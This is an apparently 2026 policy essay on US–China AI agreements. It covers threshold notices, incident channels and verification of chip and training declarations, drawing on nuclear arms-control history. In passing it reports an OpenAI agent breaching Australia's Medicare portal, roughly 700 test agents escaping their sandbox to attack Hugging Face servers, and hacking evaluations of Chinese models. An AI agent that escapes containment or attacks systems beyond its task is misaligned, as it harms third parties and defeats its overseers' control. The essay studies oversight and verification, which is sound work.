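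The case starts from the fear of being the only one to stop. Even if Washington and Beijing would both prefer a joint pause to a race, each might keep going, because pausing while the other secretly continued would be worse than racing. In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) concludes that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification. Scher and colleagues predict that each government would assume the other was hiding chips, even if both had joined willingly.

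Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. MIRI's *Summary* lists the precedents behind each article. Continuous monitoring with cameras and sensors comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check what states declare about their nuclear material. Short-notice inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the sharing of test data comes from START I, a 1991 treaty between Washington and Moscow.

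Anthony Aguirre had proposed a simpler arrangement on the same nuclear model in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). The United States, China and other chipmaking countries would create an agency like the IAEA. Holders of advanced AI hardware would tell both their own government and the agency how much computation it performed, and the member states would agree on legal limits.

These proposals require much more openness about chips than about what models can do. In MIRI's draft, a joint technical body would test new models and could give governments a summary of the results, but no government would get access to another's models without the owner's permission. This partly answers Coe and Vaynman's point that inspection can expose the inspected state to attack, because a neutral body, not a rival, would do the testing. Some danger remains, since Scher and colleagues admit that verification might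 leak sensitive information. They also admit that their treaty would give up the American lead.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a path to the treaty that begins with a modest accord. First, the two presidents would promise not to use AI for certain purposes and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. Each government would also start tracking its AI chips and publish limited data about them. Only in the next stage would the two governments exchange confidential yearly reports on what their most consequential systems can do, what hardware runs them and where the data centres are. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. Still, it shows that they don't object to starting with promises as long as further steps follow.

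According to Barnett's paper, the delay matters because developers need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years, and inspectors would have to find much smaller sites. If a developer had already trained a dangerous model, no government could prove to another that every copy was gone. If a modest accord took several years to lead to disclosure, disclosure might therefore no longer be enough.

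The argument also has a Chinese advocate, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, who rejects the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating. That advice is close to Beijing's position on nuclear transparency. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) takes as its precedent Cold War arms control, which used satellites and inspections because neither side trusted the other. Dong suggests that third parties run repeatable tests before an AI model's release, and that developers keep tamper-evident records of what the model does afterwards. Cryptography could prove that an event took place without exposing the model. Dong also complains that American institutions now write the standards for American firms' products, so Chinese support for verification would presumably depend on joint tests.

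The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, takes a position between the camps. In a 2026 report, it recommended that Washington use the bilateral dialogue itself to prepare verification measures.

### How much a signature reveals

MIRI's argument rests on the idea that a promise tells an outsider little if it costs nothing to make. Suppose an outsider gives even odds that a state is sincere about restraint. A sincere state always signs the accord, and an insincere one signs nine times in ten, because signing is free and refusing looks bad. The chance that a state that signs is sincere is

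0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53.

The signature raises an outsider's confidence that the state is sincere from 50 percent to about 53 percent. If the accord also required something that an insincere state would accept only one time in ten, such as inspections, a signature would raise that confidence to 91 percent.

Requiring disclosure is not always so informative, since sincere states may also have reasons to refuse. A weaker state may fear exposing how far behind it is. If half of sincere states refused for that reason, a signature would still raise the outsider's confidence in a state's sincerity to 83 percent, but a refusal would lower it only to 36 percent. Washington would therefore be wrong to treat a Chinese refusal to disclose as proof of bad faith.

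A promise to disclose is also easy to make if nobody can check it. A government could agree to give notice when its AI systems cross a capability threshold and then never do so. The objection that promises are easy to make is therefore an argument for verification, and it supports disclosure mainly because a declaration gives inspectors or intelligence agencies something to check.

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin showed that talk alone can be informative when the speaker and the listener want compatible things. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and one signals that she will keep right, the other can believe her, because misleading him would make them both crash. Farrell and Rabin ask whether a speaker would want a statement believed only if it were true. The driver would, but a government that promises to pause its AI training would want its rival to believe the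 promise even if it planned to carry on in secret.

The two governments' interests align most closely on accidents. If a Chinese military drone strays because its software has failed, both Beijing and Washington want Washington to know that it was not an attack. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) recommends cooperation of this kind, including exchanges about system failures and channels for use in a crisis. She aims to reduce miscalculation and does not expect the cooperation to produce trust. But a government that had ordered the drone to attack might also call it a malfunction. The claim is easier to believe if the government also does something a liar would avoid, such as recalling its other drones.

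Terrorist misuse fits the condition less well. Neither government wants a terrorist group to get help with a pathogen, so each has good reason to believe the other's warning about a particular group. A promise not to publish dangerous models is harder to believe, because Chinese companies win users by publishing theirs and Beijing might hope that only American companies would hold back. Xiao herself observes that each government first asks whether a proposal would help the other side.

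Whether the two governments can believe each other's messages about loss of control depends on timing. Emily Otto, a contributor to Lewis and colleagues' forecasts, expects that either country would try frantically to stop an AI system that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction. A call for help would then be credible, because neither country would gain from faking it. Earlier, while such a system still offered an advantage, each government would want the other to stop first. The theory therefore supports the incident channel that the two governments promised in September, but gives little support to promises about which systems to build.

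MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements as signs of willingness to coordinate, including Xi's call in July for stronger measures "to forestall loss of control". McGuire would dismiss such speeches, and MIRI's own reasoning about unverified promises gives him some reason to.

### Does a weak accord create false assurance?

Some critics think a modest accord is worse than none, because officials and the public will believe the problem is under control. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) feared that the September summit would look like a "fatal blunder" if a serious AI incident followed. He noted that the new hotline might amount to Bessent and a Chinese vice premier agreeing to pick up their phones. He also cited a WIRED report that a more formal version had neither Trump's approval nor China's explicit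 agreement. Someone who read only the official announcements would have thought more was in place.

This objection fits poorly with the idea that a promise reveals almost nothing if making it requires no sacrifice. If everyone understood that, a signature would reassure nobody. It can falsely reassure only people who read too much into it, and voters are more likely to do that than officials who follow China for a living.

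So far, there is little direct evidence in American policy that the US has lowered its guard towards China. About a month after the presidents agreed in May to hold talks on AI, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most capable models, according to Brookings. Udinmwen reported that Washington also strengthened its ban on Chinese companies as Trump and Xi reached the Shenzhen accord. Chip exports are a possible exception. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the May summit as the start of a shift from blanket chip controls towards case-by-case approval, and Reuters reported during the summit that the Commerce Department had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. But the presidents were also negotiating over trade, and American chipmakers had long wanted the sales, so the AI dialogue may have had nothing to do with it.

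These cases all concern export controls and company bans. Nobody seems to have examined whether an accord leads governments to spend less on testing models or on monitoring the other side's laboratories, which is the effect that would matter most.

The charge that weak accords use up political will is even harder to test, because it depends on a stronger accord having been available, and in September one probably was not. Two days before Xi's main meetings at the White House, Trump told the United Nations that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Afterwards he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Prescott, who quotes both remarks, blames a lack of will rather than the dialogue, and would welcome an understanding in which the two countries act in parallel.

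Alarming events also seem to create political will. According to Brookings, the movement to restart the talks gained force in April, when Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Mythos. That alarm led to a dialogue in May and a list of promises in September, but by late November there was no public sign that the dialogue's next round had taken place. The critics have a point here, because the pressure to act might have lasted longer if the two governments had had nothing to announce.

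### Where the supporters and critics of modest accords disagree

Four disputes separate the supporters of modest accords from their critics:

- Supporters think that regular contact between specialists, together with reports of accidents, will give each government a fair idea of the dangers in the other's AI. Critics answer that neither would reliably reveal a dangerous ability before it did harm, as a threshold notice could. The value of such a notice depends on how much each government already learns from published models and its own intelligence.
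- MIRI wants governments to start declaring their chips now, because the chips are still concentrated in a few large data centres. Sheehan and MacCarthy and Schonander would leave limits until later, and their talks would produce no figures for inspectors to check. McGuire thinks that nobody could verify an agreement at present, with or without declarations.
- Critics such as Harding think that Americans should distrust a deal they cannot verify. A stricter deal would have to overcome a different kind of American resistance, since the United States would have to disclose its own capabilities too and Trump rejects international control of AI.
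- Godek and Elmgren expect a narrow, regular dialogue to last and become more useful, and MIRI's staged path also begins with promises. McGuire expects talks alone to leave Beijing's position where it is. Earlier accords that began without any means of checking, such as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, are the main evidence on who is right.

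## What is lost in early warning

A threshold notice is sent while a dangerous model is still in the laboratory, and its usefulness depends on what the receiving government could have found out itself. Washington and Beijing already learn a lot about each other's AI, because Chinese companies publish most of their models and American companies write at length about theirs. But neither government has a dependable way to learn about a model that its developer keeps private.

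### What Washington can see

The best public evidence on Chinese models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. CAISI downloads a model's parameters, runs the model on its own servers and tests it on hacking, programming, science and mathematics.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had seen, and put it about eight months behind the best American models, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results had implied a lag of about two months. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included some non-public tests. On one of these, which requires the model to rewrite a software tool in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored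 78 percent.

The next model CAISI assessed was GLM-5.2, released on 16 June by Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking, which put it about six months behind in general but only four in hacking. Z.ai had published no hacking results, so Washington would have known neither figure without its own tests. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that required it to write working attacks on software.

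Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and the most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. The testers also ran the models in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

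The two institutes published these results on 23 July, a week after the release and four days before Moonshot was due to publish the parameters. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, a month after that model came out. The longest delay was for DeepSeek-R1, in early 2025. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested the model within a week, and that the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. An accord with China would not have shortened that delay.

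Chinese institutions publish less. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is the most useful exception, because it defines a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross. It found no model over a red line and none over the yellow line for hacking, but it could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons. Chinese companies rarely do anything similar. According to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), the research group Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

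American intelligence adds to this, though outsiders can only guess how much. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot used advanced chips in Thailand and trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Just Security. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models in this way, Huxiu reported. These findings concern how Chinese companies build their models. American agencies may also know what some unreleased Chinese models can do, but they have not said so.

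### What the tests miss

Moonshot itself has shown how much a test of published parameters can miss. On 24 October it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking material from the training data because it did not want to publish parameters that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model Moonshot planned to publish scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking benchmark, while a similar version without those precautions scored 90.5 percent. CAISI can download the weaker version, but it knows about the stronger, unpublished one only because Moonshot chose to disclose it.

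This was a responsible decision, but as Chinese developers become more careful about publishing dangerous abilities, foreign testers will see less of what those developers can do. A threshold notice would then matter more than it does today.

Military systems are even harder to observe. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Its report includes an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and a classified annex. CAISI could test the public version of GLM-5.2, but if an army trained a copy further on its own hacking data, that test would measure only the original model's capabilities.

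Beijing has different sources, including the system cards that American developers usually publish with major models to describe how they tested them and what they found. Some of these come close to a threshold notice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wanted to make a biological weapon. That announcement was public, so Chinese officials could read it. But system cards normally come out at the same time as the model, and the Pentagon does not publish them for its own systems.

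### How far the American lead replaces a notice

There is a good argument that Washington loses little without Chinese notices. As long as American developers reach each dangerous ability first, American officials learn about it from their own companies and can start preparing before a Chinese model has it. A Chinese notice would then only confirm what they expected.

The argument depends on the size of the lead, and published estimates vary. In the spring, McGuire and CAISI both put it at about eight months. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, gave a range of three to twelve months, according to the Chinese translation on Huxiu. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

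Chinese media prefer to express the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Huxiu gives 2.7 percent, taken from Stanford University's AI index. That figure compares two scores from a website where people choose which of two answers they prefer. The leading American model had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 39. The percentage means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If the website added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent even though the models were the same. A 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 55 percent of the time.

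CAISI uses a similar scale for a different purpose, which is to estimate how likely a model is to complete a task. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so the ratio of their odds is

10^((1260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14.

On a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of completing, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about one time in fifteen. Task completion is the better measure of dangerous abilities because an attacker needs a model that can finish a difficult job, whether or not its answers are pleasant to read. CAISI is an American agency comparing American products with foreign ones, but it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published results to check that it was running the model properly.

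An eight-month lead is large in hacking, where McGuire says models double in capability every four months. Still, in three situations it would not replace a notice.

The lead may shrink. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth in the overall ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model, and a DeepSeek model came second in the firm's hacking ranking, according to 박 (2026), *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. These results look very different from CAISI's, possibly because CAISI switches off the safeguards on American models before it tests their hacking, while a commercial firm may have to test the public versions, which refuse some of the tasks. If so, the hacking ranking is weak evidence of which country's developers are ahead, but it is some evidence of what capabilities criminals can get, since they too would have to use the guarded American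 versions.

The US lead also differs by field. DeepSeek V4 was far behind GPT-5.5 in programming, but on a test of scientific reasoning it scored 74 percent, against 79 for GPT-5.5 and 72 for Claude Opus 4.6. *Red Lines* reports that the older DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6. China could therefore lag by eight months on average and not lag at all in one dangerous speciality, particularly one in which it has more data or specialists.

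Finally, Chinese developers may publish less. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) calls the reaction overblown because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. It adds that many specialists think Beijing could later use the framework to control its AI industry. If Beijing did so, Washington would still know what American models could do but would lose its best check on how far Chinese models lagged behind them.

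### Three events from 2026

An incident notice follows harm or a near miss, while a threshold notice comes before either. Three events from this year show what each would have contributed.

The first is the near-boarding of a Chinese cargo ship in the spring, after a chatbot helped American analysts to misidentify its cargo. CNN made it public on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). There is no public sign that Washington had told Beijing. Huxiu noted that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked about it by reporters, claimed to know nothing of the matter. No accord in force that spring required a call, and the incident channel promised in September, once it opens, would require one only if the two sides decide that near misses count. A threshold notice would not have helped,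 because the chatbot had made a mistake and had no dangerous ability to report. A modest accord with a working incident channel is the right remedy for this kind of danger.

In June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". A US–China accord would not have required anyone to warn Australia. Even if the portal had been Chinese, such minor damage would probably not have counted as an incident under Godek and Elmgren's proposal, which covers only events that call for an urgent, large-scale response. A notice that a model had crossed a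 capability threshold would have added little, because the ability was already known. In testing before July, UK AISI and CAISI had seen four publicly available models complete their simulated attack on a company network. The Australians needed a prompt report of the breach.

The third event is the best evidence for threshold notices. On 5 December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. It then briefed Britain's cyber security agency, which confirmed the discovery, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American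 networks to move faster to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. The Chinese government presumably learned of the weaknesses when the public did.

Nobody had been harmed, so a modest accord would not have required a message to Beijing. Yet the two companies gave a warning without naming the algorithms or describing their methods, and a threshold notice involves little more than that. Their statement also created a risk, because every capable mathematician and AI developer now knows that there are weaknesses to find. Since two companies found some independently, a third may soon do the same.

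If a Chinese laboratory had made the discovery first, Beijing would have had no obligation to tell Washington. The American lead would have offered little protection, because a developer that trails by eight months on average can still be first to a result that depends on one good idea.

### How much time a notice buys

Early notice of a dangerous capability lets defenders start preparing before a model is released. Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, that a model crosses a capability threshold in month 0 and its developer releases it in month 4 without having given notice. Outsiders need a month to test it, so they understand the danger in month 5. Defences, such as repairing vulnerable software or screening orders for dangerous DNA, take another three months and are ready in month 8. From month 4 to month 8, anyone can use the model against unprepared targets.

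If the developer's government sends a notice in month 1, the other side can start work that month and finish in month 4, when the model is released, so the exposure disappears. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Scenario | Others learn of the ability | Defences are ready | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | Month 5 | Month 8 | 4 |
| No notice, but testing takes only a week | Month 4¼ | Month 7¼ | 3¼ |
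| Notice in month 1 | Month 1 | Month 4 | 0 |
| No notice, and defences take seven months | Month 5 | Month 12 | 8 |
| Notice in month 1, and defences take seven months | Month 1 | Month 8 | 4 |
| No release and no notice; the owner uses the model secretly from month 2, and victims notice in month 6 | Month 6 | Month 9 | 7 |
| No release, but a notice in month 1; secret use starts in month 2 | Month 1 | Month 4 | 2 |
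| A government promises notices but does not send one, and testers start two months late | Month 7 | Month 10 | 6 |

Testing every model as quickly as CAISI tested Kimi K3 would save only three weeks, because most of the lost time is the four months that a model spends in the laboratory, where CAISI cannot reach it. Seven months is also a realistic time for preparing defences against some threats. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know more about the cryptographic weaknesses than anyone else, expect to move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

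The American lead makes a Chinese notice less useful as early warning. If an American model crossed the same threshold eight months before the Chinese one, Washington could have started its defences in month −8 and been ready for the Chinese release in month 4, as long as the defences took no more than twelve months. A Chinese notice in month 1 would come nine months after Washington's own warning. On these assumptions, a notice gives Washington extra time only when China reaches an ability more than a month before the United States does.

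Beijing, by contrast, has no earlier warning from its own laboratories, so an American notice in month 1 would bring its defences forward by four months at every threshold. While the American lead lasts, China gains more from American notices than the United States gains from Chinese ones, which is a serious obstacle to exchanging them.

The calculation overstates the benefit of the American lead in one respect, because it assumes that officials start paying for defences as soon as an American laboratory reports an ability. Governments often wait until a threat is closer, and a model that stays behind an American company's safeguards is a smaller threat than one that anyone can download and alter. A Chinese notice with a release date could give officials a deadline where they had only a general worry.

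A model can cause harm while it is still private. In Huxiu's account of an OpenAI incident in July, about 700 of roughly 1,200 test agents escaped their closed testing environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Thorbecke, the head of Hugging Face has wondered what would have happened if his company had not disclosed the attack. Notice that a private model exists would help in such cases, and also if a thief stole a copy. Owners would be least likely to give notice if they meant to use the model for spying or sabotage, because doing so would spoil the operation.

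A false notice can also do harm. A government might exaggerate to look stronger, or a laboratory might misread a test, and the other side would spend three months preparing for an ability that nobody had. Part of that work would still be useful, since the software repairs would remain in place. But after a few false alarms officials would start to ignore the warnings, and a bluff might persuade a rival to speed up its own programme.

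Silence is the more dangerous problem. Suppose American analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that a Chinese model has crossed a threshold, and that Beijing would report a crossing half the time. If no notice arrives, the chance should fall to

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18.

If Beijing would report only one crossing in ten, the chance barely changes, to 28 percent. In either case, an official would be wrong to take silence to mean that there was nothing to worry about. The last row of the table shows that if testers relax because they expect to be notified, their country ends up worse off than if nobody had promised anything. Notices are therefore worth having only if each side keeps testing as if none would come.

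### The smallest useful notice

In a Cold War precedent, Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear weapons accidents and planned missile launches. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed an AI version, with a hotline for incidents and advance notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. He pointed out that American developers already had to report large training runs to their own government. Trump revoked the order requiring those reports in 2025.

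Notice of a training run would come even earlier than a threshold notice, but it tells the other side less about danger, because developers often do not know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. It also gives away something about the sender's computing power. A threshold notice can be shorter and more informative. The timeline suggests that it needs only four items:

- which threshold on an agreed list the system has reached
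- the date on which it did so
- the earliest date on which the developer might release it, and whether it would publish the parameters
- whether any copy has left the developer's control

The recipient learns from the first two items what to defend against and how long the ability has existed. The release date shows how much time is left. The recipient also needs to know whether the developer will publish the parameters, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. The fourth item covers theft and escape, which make the release date irrelevant. The notice leaves out the laboratory, the model's name, its scores and the method. A complete notice could read: "A system in our country reached threshold 3 on 2 March. Release is possible from July, without parameters. We know of no copies elsewhere."

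Most of the negotiation would be over the list. Thresholds can go out of date quickly, as the simulated network attack shows. If the two governments had agreed in early 2026 to report any model that could complete it, by July the Americans would have had at least four publicly available models to report, and Beijing would have learned nothing from the notices. A useful threshold has to be ahead of what public models can do, and the two sides would have to replace it every few months. They would also need a pass mark. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. With a pass mark of five, Kimi K3 would not have to be reported, although an attacker who could afford ten attempts might need only one success.

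The deadline for a notice depends on how long defences take. If they take three months, the notice has to arrive at least three months before release. A deadline set relative to release would not cover models that stay private, but one counted from the test would, for example 30 days after the developer confirms the result. In either country, the developer would first have to tell its own government. Anthropic and OpenAI did so with their cryptographic findings, and Washington could not have sent a notice without hearing from them.

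Neither government is likely to include its military systems at the start, so a first agreement would probably cover only commercial developers. It would then apply mostly to models that outsiders can eventually test, and would leave out the ones each side has the fewest other ways to learn about.

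## What later verification would lack

A government could send a false threshold notice, or promise to limit its AI and then not do so. Detecting either takes verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or intelligence that a state is keeping its commitments. Verification usually starts from a baseline declaration, a first list of what each state holds, which a modest accord does not include. The omission matters less if intelligence agencies can check compliance without a list, or if the two governments could still write a reliable one years from now.

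### How inspectors use a list

Each state first lists what it holds, such as its data centres and the number of AI chips in each. Inspectors then visit some of the listed sites, chosen at random. If a site does not match its entry, the mismatch is evidence against the state, which has to explain it.

Inspectors can learn a lot without visiting every site, because the state does not know which ones they will pick. Suppose a list has N entries, d of them are false, and inspectors check n. The chance that they find at least one false entry is

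P = 1 − C(N−d, n) ÷ C(N, n).

C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no false entry. If a state declares 100 sites, 5 of the entries are false and inspectors visit 20, then

P = 1 − C(95, 20) ÷ C(100, 20) ≈ 0.68.

The table gives the chance for other samples from the same 100 sites.

| Sites inspected | Chance of catching 1 false entry | Chance of catching at least one of 5 |
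|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |
| 37 | 37% | 91% |
| 50 | 50% | 97% |

A single lie is hard to catch, but a state that lies about several sites runs a serious risk of being caught. If inspectors draw a fresh sample of 20 the next year and the five false entries are still there, the chance of having caught at least one rises from 68 to 90 percent. This assumes that inspectors always recognise a false entry when they see it. If they miss one in five of the false entries they inspect, the first-year chance falls from 68 to 59 percent.

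The formula doesn't cover sites that the state left off the list. If a state truthfully declares 100 sites and hides five more, d is zero and so is P, no matter how many of the 100 the inspectors visit. To find the hidden five, they need other sources, such as satellite images, sales records or an informant.

The list is still useful at that point, because it makes the hidden site a breach in itself. Without a list, a satellite image of an unfamiliar data centre shows only that the data centre exists. If the other side has signed a list that leaves it out, the same image proves that the list is incomplete.

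### What happened with nuclear weapons

North Korea's first nuclear declaration was inaccurate and incomplete, and different methods exposed the two faults. North Korea submitted it to the International Atomic Energy Agency on 4 May 1992, according to the IAEA's 1993 report on the case, and inspections began that month. Inspectors took samples at a nearly finished plant that extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. According to a French text of the IAEA report, North Korea had declared that the plutonium and liquid waste held there came from a single campaign in 1990. If that was true, the traces in the waste should have matched the plutonium. They did not, and the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says the analysis pointed to undeclared plutonium.

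The agency learned of the missing sites from the United States, which gave it satellite images of two structures that were not on the list, both of a type that normally stores nuclear waste. According to a United Nations account, the North Koreans had disguised them with planted trees and other camouflage. Waste from those buildings could have shown how much plutonium the country had really separated. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked for samples in late 1992, and a North Korean minister replied that taking them would not be "normal" during such a visit, according to Blix's IAEA statement. North Korea then refused access, saying the buildings were military, and in February 1993 it rejected a formal demand for a special inspection.

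The declaration therefore gave the agency a specific, documented contradiction but no power to force access. About ten years later, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* said that the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, agreed on limits before either had given the other a list of its missiles. Their first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missiles on land and at sea for five years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022). The Soviet delegation supplied no official list, so the negotiators worked from American figures. Each side relied on its national technical means, its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools. According to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026),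 treaties from this one onwards have explicitly allowed such means and forbidden each side to interfere with the other's. These means suited a freeze because American analysts could see whether Soviet crews were digging new missile silos without needing an agreed total.

The second strategic arms treaty, in 1979, set separate limits for missiles that carried several warheads. Satellites could photograph a missile's silo but could not count the warheads inside, so the negotiators added an agreed data base in which each country declared its weapons by category. The United States declared 1,054 launchers for land-based long-range missiles, 550 of them for missiles with several warheads, in the memorandum of 18 June 1979 that the Federation of American Scientists hosts. Neither country ratified the treaty, but both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's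 *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022).

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went much further, banning all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each government listed its missiles and launchers by site, and soon after the treaty took effect in June 1988, inspectors visited the sites to check the lists. They then watched the two sides destroy a total of 2,692 missiles over three years. But the Soviet list was incomplete. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had Soviet missiles of a banned type, which Moscow had transferred before the treaty and never mentioned. Inspectors would not have found these missiles even by checking every entry on the Soviet list.

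The United States and Russia exchanged such lists under New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic weapons, until Moscow suspended its participation in 2023. Both sides then went back to relying on satellites and other intelligence. In December 2025, two months before the treaty was due to expire, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated it, urged both governments to resume the exchanges. According to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), she argued that this would "level set" what each knew about the other's forces. She thought a last accurate list was worth having even if the treaty was about to end.

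Two governments can thus agree on a limit without a declaration if each can see the limited object for itself. They need a declaration when the limit depends on something outsiders cannot see, such as the number of warheads inside a missile. A very large data centre can be seen from outside, like a missile silo, but the models running in it are as hidden as the warheads.

### What governments could declare about AI

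Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed account of how governments could check AI declarations. Their working paper, mostly by researchers at the American research organisation RAND, covers rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. They borrow the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration, whose entries are true, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Owners of large computing clusters would declare both what they own and what they use it for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

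- The declared work really took place as described.
- The declared models comply with the rules.
- Known data centres are not doing undeclared work on the side.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large number of chips scattered over many places.

Baker and colleagues judge a whole system by the weakest of the four checks, because a government that wanted to cheat would look for that one.

Chips are the easiest thing to declare and count. In the simplest arrangement, each chip has a serial number and inspectors ask to see a random selection. Suppose a state declares a million chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them to another site. If inspectors ask for 300 chips, the chance that at least one is missing is about 95 percent. If the state moved only 1,000, the chance falls to 26 percent, and inspectors would have to ask for about 3,000 chips to raise it to 95 percent again.

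A dishonest owner would prefer to leave the moved chips off the list. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, so inspectors could draw the sample from its records instead. If they asked to see a chip that the owner had moved and left off the list, the owner could not show it to them. This works less well for smuggled chips, which the records show as sold to somebody else, and for chips made in Chinese factories, because the records would then be in Chinese hands.

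Training runs are harder to check. A developer could declare the data and code it used to train a model, and inspectors could rerun random parts of the training on their own secure computers and compare the results. They could also compare the power the chips drew with the power the declared work should have needed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all of a cluster's data traffic as raw evidence of what the cluster did. The method works only for clusters that inspectors know about.

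Inspecting a model to verify its test results may expose secrets. Baker and colleagues would instead run the agreed tests on the declared model inside a computer that both sides had vetted and that could send out only a pass or a fail. A government could then prove a test result without handing over the model. Some chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties combine secret data for one agreed purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

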